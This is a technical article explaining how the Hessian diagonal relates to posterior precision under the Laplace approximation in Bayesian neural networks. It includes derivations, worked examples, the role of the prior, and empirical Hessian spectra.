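# The Hessian diagonal and posterior precision in Bayesian neural networks

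## What are the posterior, the precision and the Hessian of a neural network?

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit N training examples. When training stops, each weight has one value, so the trained network is a single point in a space with one axis per weight.

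A Bayesian neural network replaces that point with a probability distribution over the whole space. Roughly, the distribution is high where the weights fit the training examples well and low where they fit badly, and its spread along a weight's axis shows how closely the data determine that weight. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. One of the oldest and least computationally demanding approximations uses the curvature of the loss at the trained point. If the loss rises steeply when one weight changes and the others stay fixed, the data seem to determine that weight closely. If the loss hardly changes, the weight could have had many other values. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight measures this curvature.

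Denker and LeCun's *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* gives two reasons why training data don't determine a network's weights exactly. Real data contain errors, and even perfect data may be too few to determine every weight, so that many different networks fit them equally well. We can then ask how far each weight could move before the network fitted its training data noticeably worse, using probability theory to define "noticeably".

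### From the loss to the posterior

Let θ denote all the weights and D the training data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the observed training labels, given the inputs. This is easy to compute for a classifier, because the network outputs a probability for each possible label. For example, if there are two training images and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on one and 0.1 on the other, the likelihood is the product, 0.08.

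The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For one example it equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label: 0.22 for the easy image and 2.30 for the hard one. The sum, 2.53, is minus the logarithm of 0.08. Minimising cross-entropy therefore maximises the likelihood. If L(θ) denotes the mean loss per example, then

p(D | θ) = exp(−N L(θ)).

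The factor N matters later because software usually reports the mean loss, while the probability of the whole data set depends on the summed loss, which is N times the mean.

Squared error, the usual loss for predicting a continuous quantity, can also be read as a negative log-likelihood. *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025) states that a categorical distribution over labels leads to cross-entropy, while Gaussian noise around the network's prediction leads to the sum of squared errors. In the Gaussian case, the negative log-likelihood of one example is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The curvature of the plain mean squared error leaves out that division, which makes it too small by a factor of 50 when σ = 0.1.

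The likelihood alone does not give a probability distribution over weights. For that, Bayesian statistics also requires a prior, p(θ), which describes what weights are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator is hard to compute because it is the integral of the numerator over every possible setting of the weights, and a modern network may have billions of weights. But the denominator does not depend on θ, so it does not affect the location of the posterior's peak or the shape of the surface around it. The peak is at the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the setting of the weights with the highest posterior density.

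Most practitioners already use a prior implicitly, because they train with weight decay. This penalty on large weights, in its standard form, adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the mean loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. A Gaussian prior that centres each weight on zero with variance 1/α leads to the same expression with a different coefficient, since minus the logarithm of the prior is (α/2)‖θ‖² plus a constant. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) use this correspondence to treat ordinary regularised training as a search for the MAP estimate. They also point out that a separate penalty for each layer, or even for each weight, corresponds to a slightly more general Gaussian prior.

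The two coefficients differ because one multiplies a penalty on a mean and the other a penalty on a sum. Training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Multiplying by N leaves the minimum where it is and gives

N L(θ) + (Nλ/2)‖θ‖²,

which is minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, provided that

α = Nλ.

With 50,000 training examples and λ = 0.0001, α is 5 and the implied prior has a standard deviation of about 0.45 for each weight. So a penalty that looks negligible next to the mean loss corresponds to a prior belief that about 95% of the weights lie between −0.9 and 0.9. The formula for α depends on how the objective is written. Daxberger and colleagues sum the loss over examples, so in their notation the penalty's coefficient needs no factor of N. If the loss is a mean and the penalty is λ‖θ‖² without the half, α doubles to 2Nλ.

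If a network is trained with one strength of weight decay and the assumed prior has a width that does not match it, the trained weights are no longer a MAP estimate, because the new posterior peaks elsewhere. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) centres its approximation on a trained network on the condition that the prior matches the weight decay.

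### Precision and the shape of a valley

The variance of a weight is the average squared distance from its mean under the posterior, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a weight with high precision is likely to be close to its mean. A weight with standard deviation 0.1 has variance 0.01 and precision 100.

Precision is a convenient quantity because, for a Gaussian, it is also a curvature. A University of Edinburgh course note, *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression*, explains this through an "energy", E, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density up to a constant. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the energy is

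E(w) = (w − μ)² / (2σ²).

This is a parabola with its lowest point at μ. Its second derivative is 1/σ² everywhere, which is the precision.

Two energy valleys both have their minimum at w = 2, but one is narrow, with a second derivative of 100, and the other is wide, with a second derivative of 1. Moving the weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the energy by 0.5 in the narrow valley and by 0.005 in the wide one. A rise of 0.5 reduces the probability density to about 61% of its peak, which for any Gaussian happens one standard deviation from the centre. In the wide valley, the weight has to move ten times as far, to 3, for the same rise. We can therefore define "noticeably worse" as a rise in energy of 0.5, which corresponds to moving the weight one standard deviation from the centre.

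With a broad prior, the energy is close to N times the mean loss, so for 50,000 examples, a rise of half a unit of energy corresponds to a rise of about 0.00001 in the mean loss. That is too small to notice on a training curve, but it still makes a real difference in probability because the energy adds up the loss over all 50,000 examples. For the same reason, more data make the valley narrower even if the mean loss keeps exactly the same shape.

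### The Hessian, its diagonal and its eigenvalues

The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the mean loss L when a network has more than one weight. It is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to weights i and j. The diagonal entry h_ii is the second derivative with respect to weight i alone, which is the curvature along that weight's axis with the other weights fixed. An off-diagonal entry h_ij is the rate at which the slope along axis i changes as weight j changes.

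H as defined here leaves out the weight-decay term, but many authors include it. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for these methods, uses the Hessian of the whole regularised loss, and the Edinburgh note differentiates the full energy. In both works the Hessian is the posterior precision itself, with the prior and the number of examples already included. A reader who moves between papers has to check which matrix H stands for.

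The diagonal is popular mostly because the full Hessian is so large. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries and would fill about four terabytes at four bytes each. The diagonal has a million entries and fills four megabytes. Denker and LeCun already cited algorithms that estimate the diagonal in time proportional to running the network.

Diagonal entries are easy to confuse with eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is also a curvature, but it belongs to a direction in weight space, and that direction generally mixes many weights. Every Hessian of a smooth loss has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the off-diagonal terms vanish. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A small example has two weights and the Hessian

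| | weight 1 | weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **weight 1** | 5 | 4 |
| **weight 2** | 4 | 5 |

Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 5, so a step of length 1 that changes only one of the weights raises the loss by half of that, 2.5. A step of the same length raises the loss by 4.5 if both weights increase equally, but by only 0.5 if one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. The curvatures in these two directions are the eigenvalues, 9 and 1, and neither appears on the diagonal. The loss surface is a long valley at 45 degrees to the axes, which the diagonal entries alone don't show.

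The exact relation is that each diagonal entry is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues:

h_ii = Σ_k e_k (v_ki)²,

where e_k is the k-th eigenvalue and v_ki is the component along weight i of its unit-length eigenvector. The squared components add up to 1 over k. In the example both weights have a half share in each direction, and half of 9 plus half of 1 is 5. Averaging loses information. A matrix with 5s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same diagonal, but its valley is perfectly round and both its eigenvalues are 5. Only when the off-diagonal entries are zero does the diagonal list the eigenvalues.

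Such troughs are common in networks. According to the Edinburgh note, the posterior of a model with many parameters is often flat in some direction, because a change in one parameter can be offset by changes in others, leaving the predictions much the same. The eigenvalue along such a direction is close to zero, but the diagonal entries for the weights involved may be large.

### The claim and its origin

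With these definitions the claim to examine fits on one line. At the trained point, the posterior precision of weight i is approximately

N h_ii + α ≈ N h_ii,

where the last step requires a broad prior, meaning an α that is small beside N h_ii. If N is 50,000 and h_ii is 0.02, the precision is about 1,000 and the standard deviation about 0.03. The prior from the earlier example, with α = 5, would change the precision by half a per cent.

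The formula comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian whose centre and curvature match the posterior's peak. Its accuracy varies. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* calls it a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution", since the full posterior of a network may have many peaks and need not look Gaussian around any of them.

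Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the one-parameter case in a memoir of 1774. Kuusela (2012), in *Laplace*, describes his problem as inferring the fraction of white tickets in an urn of white and black tickets from those drawn so far. Laplace took every fraction to be equally likely beforehand. Fischer (2025), in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, restates the result in modern terms. After n draws with a fraction f of white tickets, the posterior for the fraction in the urn is approximately Gaussian, with centre f and precision n / (f(1 − f)). This precision is N h_ii for a model with a single parameter and a flat prior, because the mean loss has second derivative 1 / (f(1 − f)) at its minimum and N is the number of draws, n. For 50 white tickets in 100 draws, the precision is 400 and the standard deviation is 0.05, compared with an exact value of 0.0493.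 For 5 in 10, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.158 and the exact value is 0.139, so the approximation is usable with ten observations and quite accurate with a hundred.

Denker and LeCun applied the idea to neural networks in 1990. They modelled the probability of the weights near a minimum as a Gaussian, set its width along each axis from the diagonal second derivative, and used it to put error bars on the outputs of a network that read handwritten digits. In place of N they used a scale factor β for overall confidence in the data, which they admitted was hard to measure. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) gave a fuller theory, with error bars on the weights as well as the outputs and a way to compare models. Daxberger and colleagues credit MacKay with first proposing the Laplace approximation for neural networks, although Denker and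 LeCun had already used a diagonal form of it.

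## Why does curvature at a minimum measure posterior precision?

A Gaussian's energy is a parabola whose curvature is the Gaussian's precision. Most other smooth functions also look like a parabola near their minimum, so Laplace's approximation fits a parabola to the posterior's energy at its minimum and uses that parabola everywhere.

### The derivation

With a Gaussian prior, the energy of the posterior is

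E(θ) = N L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖².

Let θ* be the MAP estimate and let δ = θ − θ* be a small displacement from it. A Taylor expansion to second order gives

E(θ* + δ) ≈ E(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀAδ,

where g is the gradient of E at θ* and A is the matrix of its second derivatives there. The last term is half the sum of A_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs of weights.

The gradient term disappears because g = 0 at θ*, a minimum of E. The loss alone still has a slope at θ*, which exactly balances the prior's pull towards zero, so N∇L(θ*) = −αθ*.

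To find A, differentiate the two parts of E twice. The first part gives NH. In the second part each weight appears only as (α/2)θ_i², which has second derivative α, and no term mixes two weights. The prior therefore adds α to every diagonal entry and nothing elsewhere:

A = NH + αI.

The posterior is proportional to exp(−E), and the constant E(θ*) cancels when the density is normalised. This leaves

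p(θ | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ (NH + αI) (θ − θ*)).

A Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ has the density

constant × exp(−½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)).

The two expressions match if μ = θ* and

Σ⁻¹ = NH + αI.

The Hessian of E at θ* is the inverse covariance of the Gaussian approximation to the posterior, which is its precision matrix. The only approximate step was dropping the third-order and higher terms of the expansion. E must also curve upwards in every direction at θ*, since otherwise the exponential doesn't fall away on all sides and can't be a Gaussian density.

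The University of Edinburgh note mentions choosing a Gaussian by matching the posterior's mean and variance, as an alternative to Laplace's method. That would give the right variance by construction, but it requires integrals over the whole weight space, while Laplace's method needs only derivatives at one point.

Signs are easy to get wrong here because some authors differentiate the log-posterior, which curves downwards at its peak, and others differentiate its negative. *Laplace Redux*, by Daxberger and colleagues, contains such slips. A figure caption gives the covariance as the negative inverse Hessian of the loss, although equation 5 in the main text correctly has no minus sign. Equation 7, also in the main text, has a stray minus sign before the prior's term, γ⁻²I, where γ² is the prior variance. A Gaussian prior can only add precision, but with N h = 3 and α = 5, the wrong sign on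 the prior gives a precision of −2 instead of 8.

Curvature can also be understood as stiffness. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and we add a small tilt, λw, to its log-posterior. The peak moves until the slope of the parabola balances the tilt, a distance of λ/A, where A is the curvature. The displacement per unit of tilt is therefore 1/A, which is the Laplace variance. *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning* (McInerney and Kallus, 2024) proves the corresponding result for a network's predictions and uses it to avoid computing the Hessian. The method trains the network a second time with a small multiple of one prediction added to the objective, then divides the change in that prediction by the multiple to estimate its variance.

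### Scaling constants

The multiplier N is correct only for the Hessian of the mean negative log-likelihood. In the table below, K is the Hessian of the function the software differentiates, and σ² is the noise variance in a regression problem.

| Function differentiated | Precision contributed by the data |
|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | K |
| Mean cross-entropy | N K |
| Sum of half the squared errors | K / σ² |
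| Mean of half the squared errors | N K / σ² |
| Mean squared error | N K / (2σ²) |

In every case the prior adds αI. If the software averages the squared error over both the examples and the network's outputs, the multiplier also includes the number of outputs.

Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples, the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, and the mean squared error has second derivative 0.5 with respect to some weight. The data then contribute a precision of 1,000 × 0.5 / 0.02 = 25,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.006. Forgetting to divide by 2σ² would give a precision of 500 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. In most regression problems σ is itself an estimate, and if it is wrong by a factor of two, the precisions for all the weights are wrong by a factor of four, though the ratios between them don't change.

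Temperature is another constant to check. A tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to the power 1/T and normalised again, where T is the temperature. This divides E by T, so the precision becomes

(NH + αI) / T.

A temperature of 0.1 makes every precision ten times as large and every standard deviation about a third as large.

Some authors temper only the likelihood. Unlu and Aitchison (2020), in *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, use a factor β that weakens the prior's part of the training objective. The precision is then NH/β + αI, as shown below. The two conventions agree when α is negligible. Unlu and Aitchison explain that β = 1 closely approximates Bayesian inference, but smaller values often improve performance. A network trained with β < 1 has smaller variances than its data and prior imply under Bayes' theorem.

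### Linear regression, where the formula is exact

If E is exactly quadratic, the Taylor expansion has no higher terms to drop. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior is the standard example. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per example, and y the vector of observed outputs. Then

E(θ) = ‖y − Xθ‖² / (2σ²) + (α/2)‖θ‖².

Both terms are quadratic in θ, and the matrix of second derivatives is

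XᵀX/σ² + αI

at every point. The posterior is exactly Gaussian with this precision matrix. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, work through the same case under the name ridge regression, with a noise variance of one.

With a single weight, the model is y = θx plus noise. If there are 25 examples with a mean squared input of 4, the noise has standard deviation 2 and the prior is flat, the posterior precision of θ is 25 × 4 / 2² = 25, so its standard deviation is 0.2. An ordinary least-squares package would report the same value as the standard error.

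The posterior precision depends only on the inputs, the noise and the prior. The outputs y determine where the posterior is centred, but not its width. The curvature is also the same everywhere, so one can evaluate it at any point. Neither property holds in general for a neural network, because its output isn't linear in its weights.

The result can still be exact for a network's last linear layer. Daxberger and colleagues describe a version of Laplace's method that treats only that layer's weights as uncertain and fixes all the others at their trained values. The fixed layers then transform the inputs, and the last layer performs linear regression on the transformed inputs. If the loss is squared error, the noise variance is known and the prior is Gaussian, the posterior for the last layer's weights given the fixed layers is exactly Gaussian.

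### A coin, where the formula is approximate

In a classifier, even the last layer has a posterior that isn't Gaussian. The simplest example is a coin that lands heads with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

The model is a one-weight classifier with no inputs. Its weight w is the log-odds of heads, so a fair coin has w = 0 and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has w = 0.847. We give w a flat prior, so α = 0.

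If a fraction f of N tosses lands heads, the mean cross-entropy is

L(w) = log(1 + e^w) − f w.

The loss has first derivative p − f, so its minimum is where p = f. Its second derivative is p(1 − p), which equals f(1 − f) at the minimum. Laplace's urn involved the same kind of data, but the parameter was the fraction itself, so the second derivative at the minimum was 1 / (f(1 − f)).

For 70 heads in 100 tosses, h = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the precision is 100 × 0.21 = 21, so the approximate variance is 1/21 ≈ 0.0476. The exact variance is ψ′(70) + ψ′(30) ≈ 0.0483, where ψ′ is the trigamma function. The curvature therefore gives a variance that is about 1.4% too small.

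For 7 heads in 10 tosses, the mean loss has the same shape, so h is still 0.21. The precision falls to 2.1 and the approximate variance rises to 0.476, which is about 13% below the exact variance of 0.548.

The tilt test gives the same approximate answer. Adding 0.1w to the log-posterior has the same effect as changing the data from 7 heads and 3 tails to 7.1 heads and 2.9 tails. The peak moves from 0.847 to 0.895, or 0.48 per unit of tilt. A smaller tilt would bring this closer to 0.476.

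The error comes from the shape of E away from its minimum. A parabola rises by 2 at two standard deviations from its lowest point. For the coin with ten tosses, E rises by 2.24 at that distance to the left of the minimum and by 1.60 to the right. The true posterior therefore has a longer tail towards large w and more variance than the parabola implies. Its mean is 0.950 and its peak is at 0.847.

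More data improves the approximation because the parabola has to fit over a shorter distance. One standard deviation is 1/√(Nh), and at that distance the quadratic term is always ½. The cubic term is proportional to N times the cube of the distance, so it shrinks as 1/√N. It raises E on one side of the minimum and lowers it on the other, which to a first approximation shifts the mean without changing the variance. The remaining error in the variance shrinks as 1/N, consistent with the roughly tenfold drop from 13% to 1.4%. This assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grows, and that the data can determine all of them.

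### How much noise can the weights tolerate?

We can also derive the formula by adding random noise to the trained weights. If a weight has low precision, a fair amount of noise should do little harm. We then ask which Gaussian noise is best.

Let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with covariance Σ, and let P be the prior. Choose Σ to minimise

(average of N L(θ) under Q) + β KL(Q ‖ P).

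KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P and is zero only when they are the same. More noise raises the average loss, while less noise raises the divergence by making Q much narrower than a broad prior. The number β sets the balance between the loss and the divergence.

For a single weight with noise variance s, the average of the summed loss is approximately

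N L(θ*) + ½ N h s.

The slope of the loss makes no difference because the noise averages to zero. The divergence between the two Gaussians is

½ [α(s + θ*²) − 1 − log(αs)].

Keeping only the terms that contain s leaves

½ N h s + (β/2)(αs − log s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

1/s = N h/β + α.

When β = 1 this is the Laplace precision, N h + α. If the prior is also broad, the best noise for this weight raises the summed loss by ½ on average, which again corresponds to a half-unit rise in energy.

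The agreement follows from the objective. When β = 1, the objective is the divergence of Q from the posterior plus a constant. If Q could be any distribution, the minimum would be the posterior, a result that Khan and Rue trace to the statistician Arnold Zellner. Restricting Q to Gaussians gives the Gaussian with the smallest divergence from the posterior, and approximating the loss by a parabola around the MAP estimate gives the Laplace approximation.

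Unlu and Aitchison derive the single-weight formula for networks by treating the noise on each weight as independent, so they need only the diagonal of the Hessian. Their version has a minus sign before the curvature because they differentiate the log-likelihood. They then turn the objective into a training method, replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information so that the curvature can never have the wrong sign.

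On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their method reached 92.4% test accuracy, compared with 90.8% for ordinary MAP training. Its calibration error, which measures how far the network's confidence differs from its actual accuracy, was 0.017, compared with 0.058 for MAP. These are the best results over several values of β. They suggest that the quadratic expansion is a useful training objective, but they don't test whether the variance of any individual weight is right. Unlu and Aitchison also warn that variances learned by sampling noise may not have converged when training stops.

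### A factor of two, and a caution

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) uses the same objective, but to measure how much information the weights contain about the training data. A weight can be stored coarsely, in few bits, if changing it doesn't affect the loss, but it needs many bits if a slight change raises the loss a lot. The divergence KL(Q ‖ P) then measures the length of the code for the weights.

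Their Proposition 2.5 gives the best noise covariance as

Σ = (β/2) (H + (β/(2λ²)) I)⁻¹,

where λ² is the prior variance, so that 1/λ² = α. Their H is the Hessian of the summed loss, which is NH in the notation used so far. The derivation above gives

Σ = β (H + (β/λ²) I)⁻¹

in their notation. The difference comes from the Taylor expansion. The average rise in a quadratic loss under the noise is ½ tr(HΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and their proof writes it as tr(HΣ). Unlu and Aitchison keep the half.

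The missing factor of one half doubles the contribution of the data. At β = 1, the printed formula gives a precision of 2H + αI instead of H + αI. For the coin with 100 tosses, it would give a precision of 42 instead of 21 and a variance of 0.024, when the exact variance is 0.048. Elsewhere in the paper, Achille and colleagues use β times the inverse Fisher information as the noise covariance for an uninformative prior, which is consistent with including the half.

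This matters little for their argument, because they vary β freely and the printed formula at β equals the corrected one at β/2, but it matters to anyone who sets β = 1 and interprets the result as a Bayesian variance.

Achille and colleagues warn against that reading. They call P and Q the "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" and say that one should never confuse them with a prior and a posterior. Both are arbitrary choices that define a code. In a small one-parameter experiment, the Gaussian code gave between 4,000 and 5,000 units of information, while the minimum over all codes was about 4. They add that the weights are fixed after training, so the posterior is degenerate, with all its probability at one point.

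This last remark uses "posterior" for the distribution of weights that training produces. The posterior in Bayes' theorem depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the data, so its width doesn't change when training ends. Still, the warning is fair, because the noise formula has a Bayesian meaning only if β = 1, P is a defensible prior, and the loss is a negative log-likelihood.

### Curvature at a point and average curvature

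Both derivations so far use the curvature at a single point. Without the quadratic approximation, the best Gaussian satisfies slightly different conditions, which Khan and Rue state and connect with Opper and Archambeau (2009), in *The Variational Gaussian Approximation Revisited*. The gradient of E must be zero on average under Q, and the precision matrix must equal the average under Q of the matrix of second derivatives:

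Σ⁻¹ = average of ∇²E(θ) under Q.

The condition on the precision follows from an identity that *Fixed-Form Variational Posterior Approximation through Stochastic Linear Regression* (2012) credits to Thomas Minka and to Opper and Archambeau. When the covariance of a Gaussian changes, the average of a smooth function under it changes at a rate equal to half the function's average Hessian. At the optimum of the objective with β = 1, this rate must balance half of Σ⁻¹, the rate at which increasing the spread of Q reduces the divergence. Evaluating the derivatives only at the centre of Q, instead of averaging them, gives Laplace's approximation again.

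The two conditions are circular, since the average depends on the Gaussian that they are supposed to determine, so a computer has to solve them by iteration. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, the solution is noticeably better than Laplace's:

| | Mean of w | Variance of w |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the peak | 0.847 | 0.476 |
| Curvature averaged over the Gaussian | 0.943 | 0.525 |
| Exact posterior | 0.950 | 0.548 |

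The averaged curvature of the mean loss is about 0.190, compared with 0.21 at the peak, because this loss flattens out on both sides. Khan and Rue illustrate a different case, in which the minimum lies right beside a steep wall. There the best Gaussian shifts towards the flatter side, while the curvature at the minimum need not reflect the wall. In another of their examples, the loss has a deep, narrow minimum and a shallower, wider one, and the averaged solution often lies in the wider one.

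Khan and Rue also show how to estimate the averaged curvature while a network trains. The algorithm adds noise from the current Gaussian to the weights before computing each derivative, and it keeps a running average of the curvature. They cite experiments by Osawa and colleagues in which a diagonal version of this method, with squared gradients in place of second derivatives, matched the performance of Adam, a standard training algorithm. The diagonal version also gave better uncertainty estimates than the same method without the added noise.

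## When can the prior be left out?

With the other weights fixed, the Laplace precision of weight i is N h_ii + α. This is approximately proportional to h_ii only if N h_ii is much larger than α. The condition applies to each weight separately, because the prior adds the same α to every weight's precision, while their curvatures may differ by many orders of magnitude.

Suppose a network is trained on 50,000 examples with a weight-decay coefficient λ of 0.0005. The prior precision is then α = Nλ = 25, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.2.

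| h_ii | N h_ii | N h_ii + α | Variance without α, relative to variance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,500 | 2,525 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 525 | 1.05 |
| 0.0005 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 51 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 25.05 | 501 |

At h_ii = 0.01, leaving out the prior overstates the variance by 5%, which hardly matters. At h_ii = 0.000001, nearly all of the weight's precision comes from the prior, so leaving it out overstates the variance by a factor of about 500 and gives a standard deviation of 4.5 instead of 0.2.

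Dividing both terms by N turns the condition into h_ii ≫ λ, so the curvature of the mean loss has to be much larger than the weight-decay coefficient. N no longer appears explicitly, so whether more data help depends on whether we hold α or λ fixed. With α fixed at 25, a hundred times as much data lowers the break-even curvature from 0.0005 to 0.000005. With λ fixed at 0.0005, the same increase in data raises the implied α to 2,500 and leaves the break-even curvature unchanged.

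The prior also makes the ratios between the weights' precisions smaller than the ratios between their curvatures. The weights in the second and last rows differ by a factor of 10,000 in curvature but only 21 in precision. Ranking the weights by precision still gives the same order as ranking them by curvature, provided that all weights share one α. If each layer has its own weight decay, a weight in a heavily penalised layer can have a higher precision than a weight with more curvature in another layer.

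In an extreme case, *Risk Bounds for Learning via Hilbert Coresets* (Douglas, Kumar and Prasanth, 2021), a paper on upper bounds for a classifier's average error, sets each weight's precision to the larger of its diagonal Hessian entry and the prior precision. It uses a prior standard deviation of 0.0001 so that random draws of the weights would behave almost exactly like the trained network. The prior precision is then 100 million, and any curvature below that has no effect, so the prior probably sets almost every variance.

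### How many directions do the data determine?

The same comparison works along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, where it has a simple meaning. Before any data arrive, the variance along every direction is 1/α. Afterwards, the variance along the k-th eigenvector is 1/(N e_k + α), where e_k is its eigenvalue. The data have therefore removed a fraction

1 − α/(N e_k + α) = N e_k/(N e_k + α)

of the prior variance. The fraction is close to 1 for a steep direction and close to 0 for a flat one. Adding it up over all directions gives the effective number of parameters:

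γ = Σ_k N e_k/(N e_k + α).

MacKay derived this sum for linear models in *Bayesian interpolation* (1992). He called the sum the number of good parameter measurements and credited the framework to Steve Gull and John Skilling. In a linear model, the MAP estimate along each direction is the best-fitting value multiplied by the same fraction, so the prior pulls the estimate almost to zero in poorly measured directions. MacKay then applied the framework to neural networks.

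γ is a count only in a loose sense. With α = 25 and N = 50,000, a direction with eigenvalue 0.000001 adds just 0.002, but a million of them add about 2,000. A γ of 2,000 could therefore mean 2,000 well-determined directions or a million directions that the data have barely touched.

Calculating γ from diagonal entries instead of eigenvalues gives a number that is at least as large, and sometimes far larger. Suppose the loss curves in only one direction, which has eigenvalue 10 and mixes 1,000 weights equally. Each weight then has h_ii = 0.01 and passes the 5% test, so the diagonal calculation gives 952 instead of 1. The prior is negligible for any one of these weights if the other 999 stay fixed, but when they can all move, the prior alone limits 999 of the 1,000 directions.

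### Measured Hessian spectra

Only a few directions of a trained network seem steep enough for the prior to be left out. Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed the eigenvalues before and after training and found a bulk concentrated around zero and a few large positive values. In bigger networks the large values stayed the same and the concentration at zero became sharper. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the network and the data separately. Adding weights only scaled the bulk, and making the data harder to separate only affected the large values. Extra weights therefore seem mostly to add directions that the data do not constrain.

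Later measurements agree. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) summarises several, including one by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), as finding that most eigenvalues are near zero and a handful are large and positive. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Dissecting Hessian* that the number of large eigenvalues is often about the number of classes. They also found that the directions of highest curvature within a layer overlapped strongly between networks trained from different random starting points, even though the weights of such networks are usually nearly perpendicular.

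Wu and colleagues explain the small number of steep directions by splitting a layer's Hessian into two factors, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. Most layers receive their inputs from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. The layer's inputs are therefore never negative, so their average dominates and the input factor has one large eigenvalue. The layer then has at most about as many steep directions as it has outputs. This pattern is often absent in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training.

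For a ten-class problem and a million weights, ten outliers would be 0.001% of the directions. Some of the other directions may also pass the test, because an eigenvalue of 0.01 looks like zero on a plot whose axis extends to 10 or more but is still 20 times λ in the running example.

The number of training examples sets a firmer limit on when the prior can be left out. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the part of the Hessian that remains when we treat the network's outputs as linear in its weights. Each example adds curvature to it in at most C − 1 directions, where C is the number of classes, because the predicted probabilities must add up to one. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, the GGN has curvature in at most 450,000 directions. A network with 11 million weights, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, therefore has no GGN curvature in at least 95% of its directions.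 Along those directions, the Laplace approximation with the GGN leaves the prior unchanged.

The average diagonal entry of the Hessian equals its average eigenvalue, so ten outlier eigenvalues of size 10 in a network with a million weights add only 0.0001 to that average, a fifth of λ. Unless the bulk of the eigenvalues adds much more, the prior contributes most of a typical weight's precision. Samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which converges on the true posterior, also suggest that the prior largely sets the posterior's scale.

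Evidence on transformers is much coarser. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) estimates Hessian spectra for Pythia, a transformer language model with 70 million weights, on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its training text. The largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues both rose as the amount of text fell. The shape of the mean loss therefore depends on the amount of data, and curvature measured on a small sample can be a poor guide to N h_ii for the full training set.

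For larger models, *HessFormer* (2025) analyses a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) analyses OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion. Both use the Lanczos method, which estimates a spectrum by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian. In *HessFormer*, rounding errors produced spurious eigenvalues after more than ten multiplications, and the 2026 paper also used ten. Ten multiplications can locate the extremes of the spectrum, but can't separate an eigenvalue of 0.01 from one of 0.000001 when the largest are far bigger. The share of directions that would pass the test in these models is therefore unknown. The OpenAI model also had very large negative eigenvalues on the text used, so its weights were not at a minimum of the loss on that text, and the 2026 paper describes its plot of the spectrum as only indicative.

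### Why confident classifiers lose curvature

A classifier can fit its training data almost perfectly and still have very little curvature. For two classes, the contribution of one example to the GGN's diagonal entry for weight i is

p(1 − p) s²,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and s is the rate at which the network's log-odds change with the weight. With more than two classes, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ takes the place of p(1 − p), where p is now the list of class probabilities. It also vanishes as one of the probabilities approaches 1.

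For ReLU networks without normalisation layers, the GGN and the full Hessian have the same diagonal. The output of such a network is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the part of the Hessian that the GGN leaves out has zeros on its diagonal.

When s = 1 for every example and the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, h_ii is 0.09 and the data contribute a precision of 4,500. At a probability of 0.999 they contribute 50, only twice the prior's 25, and at 0.99999 they contribute 0.5. Raising the log-odds further barely changes a probability that is already close to 1, so a wide range of weights fits the data about equally well.

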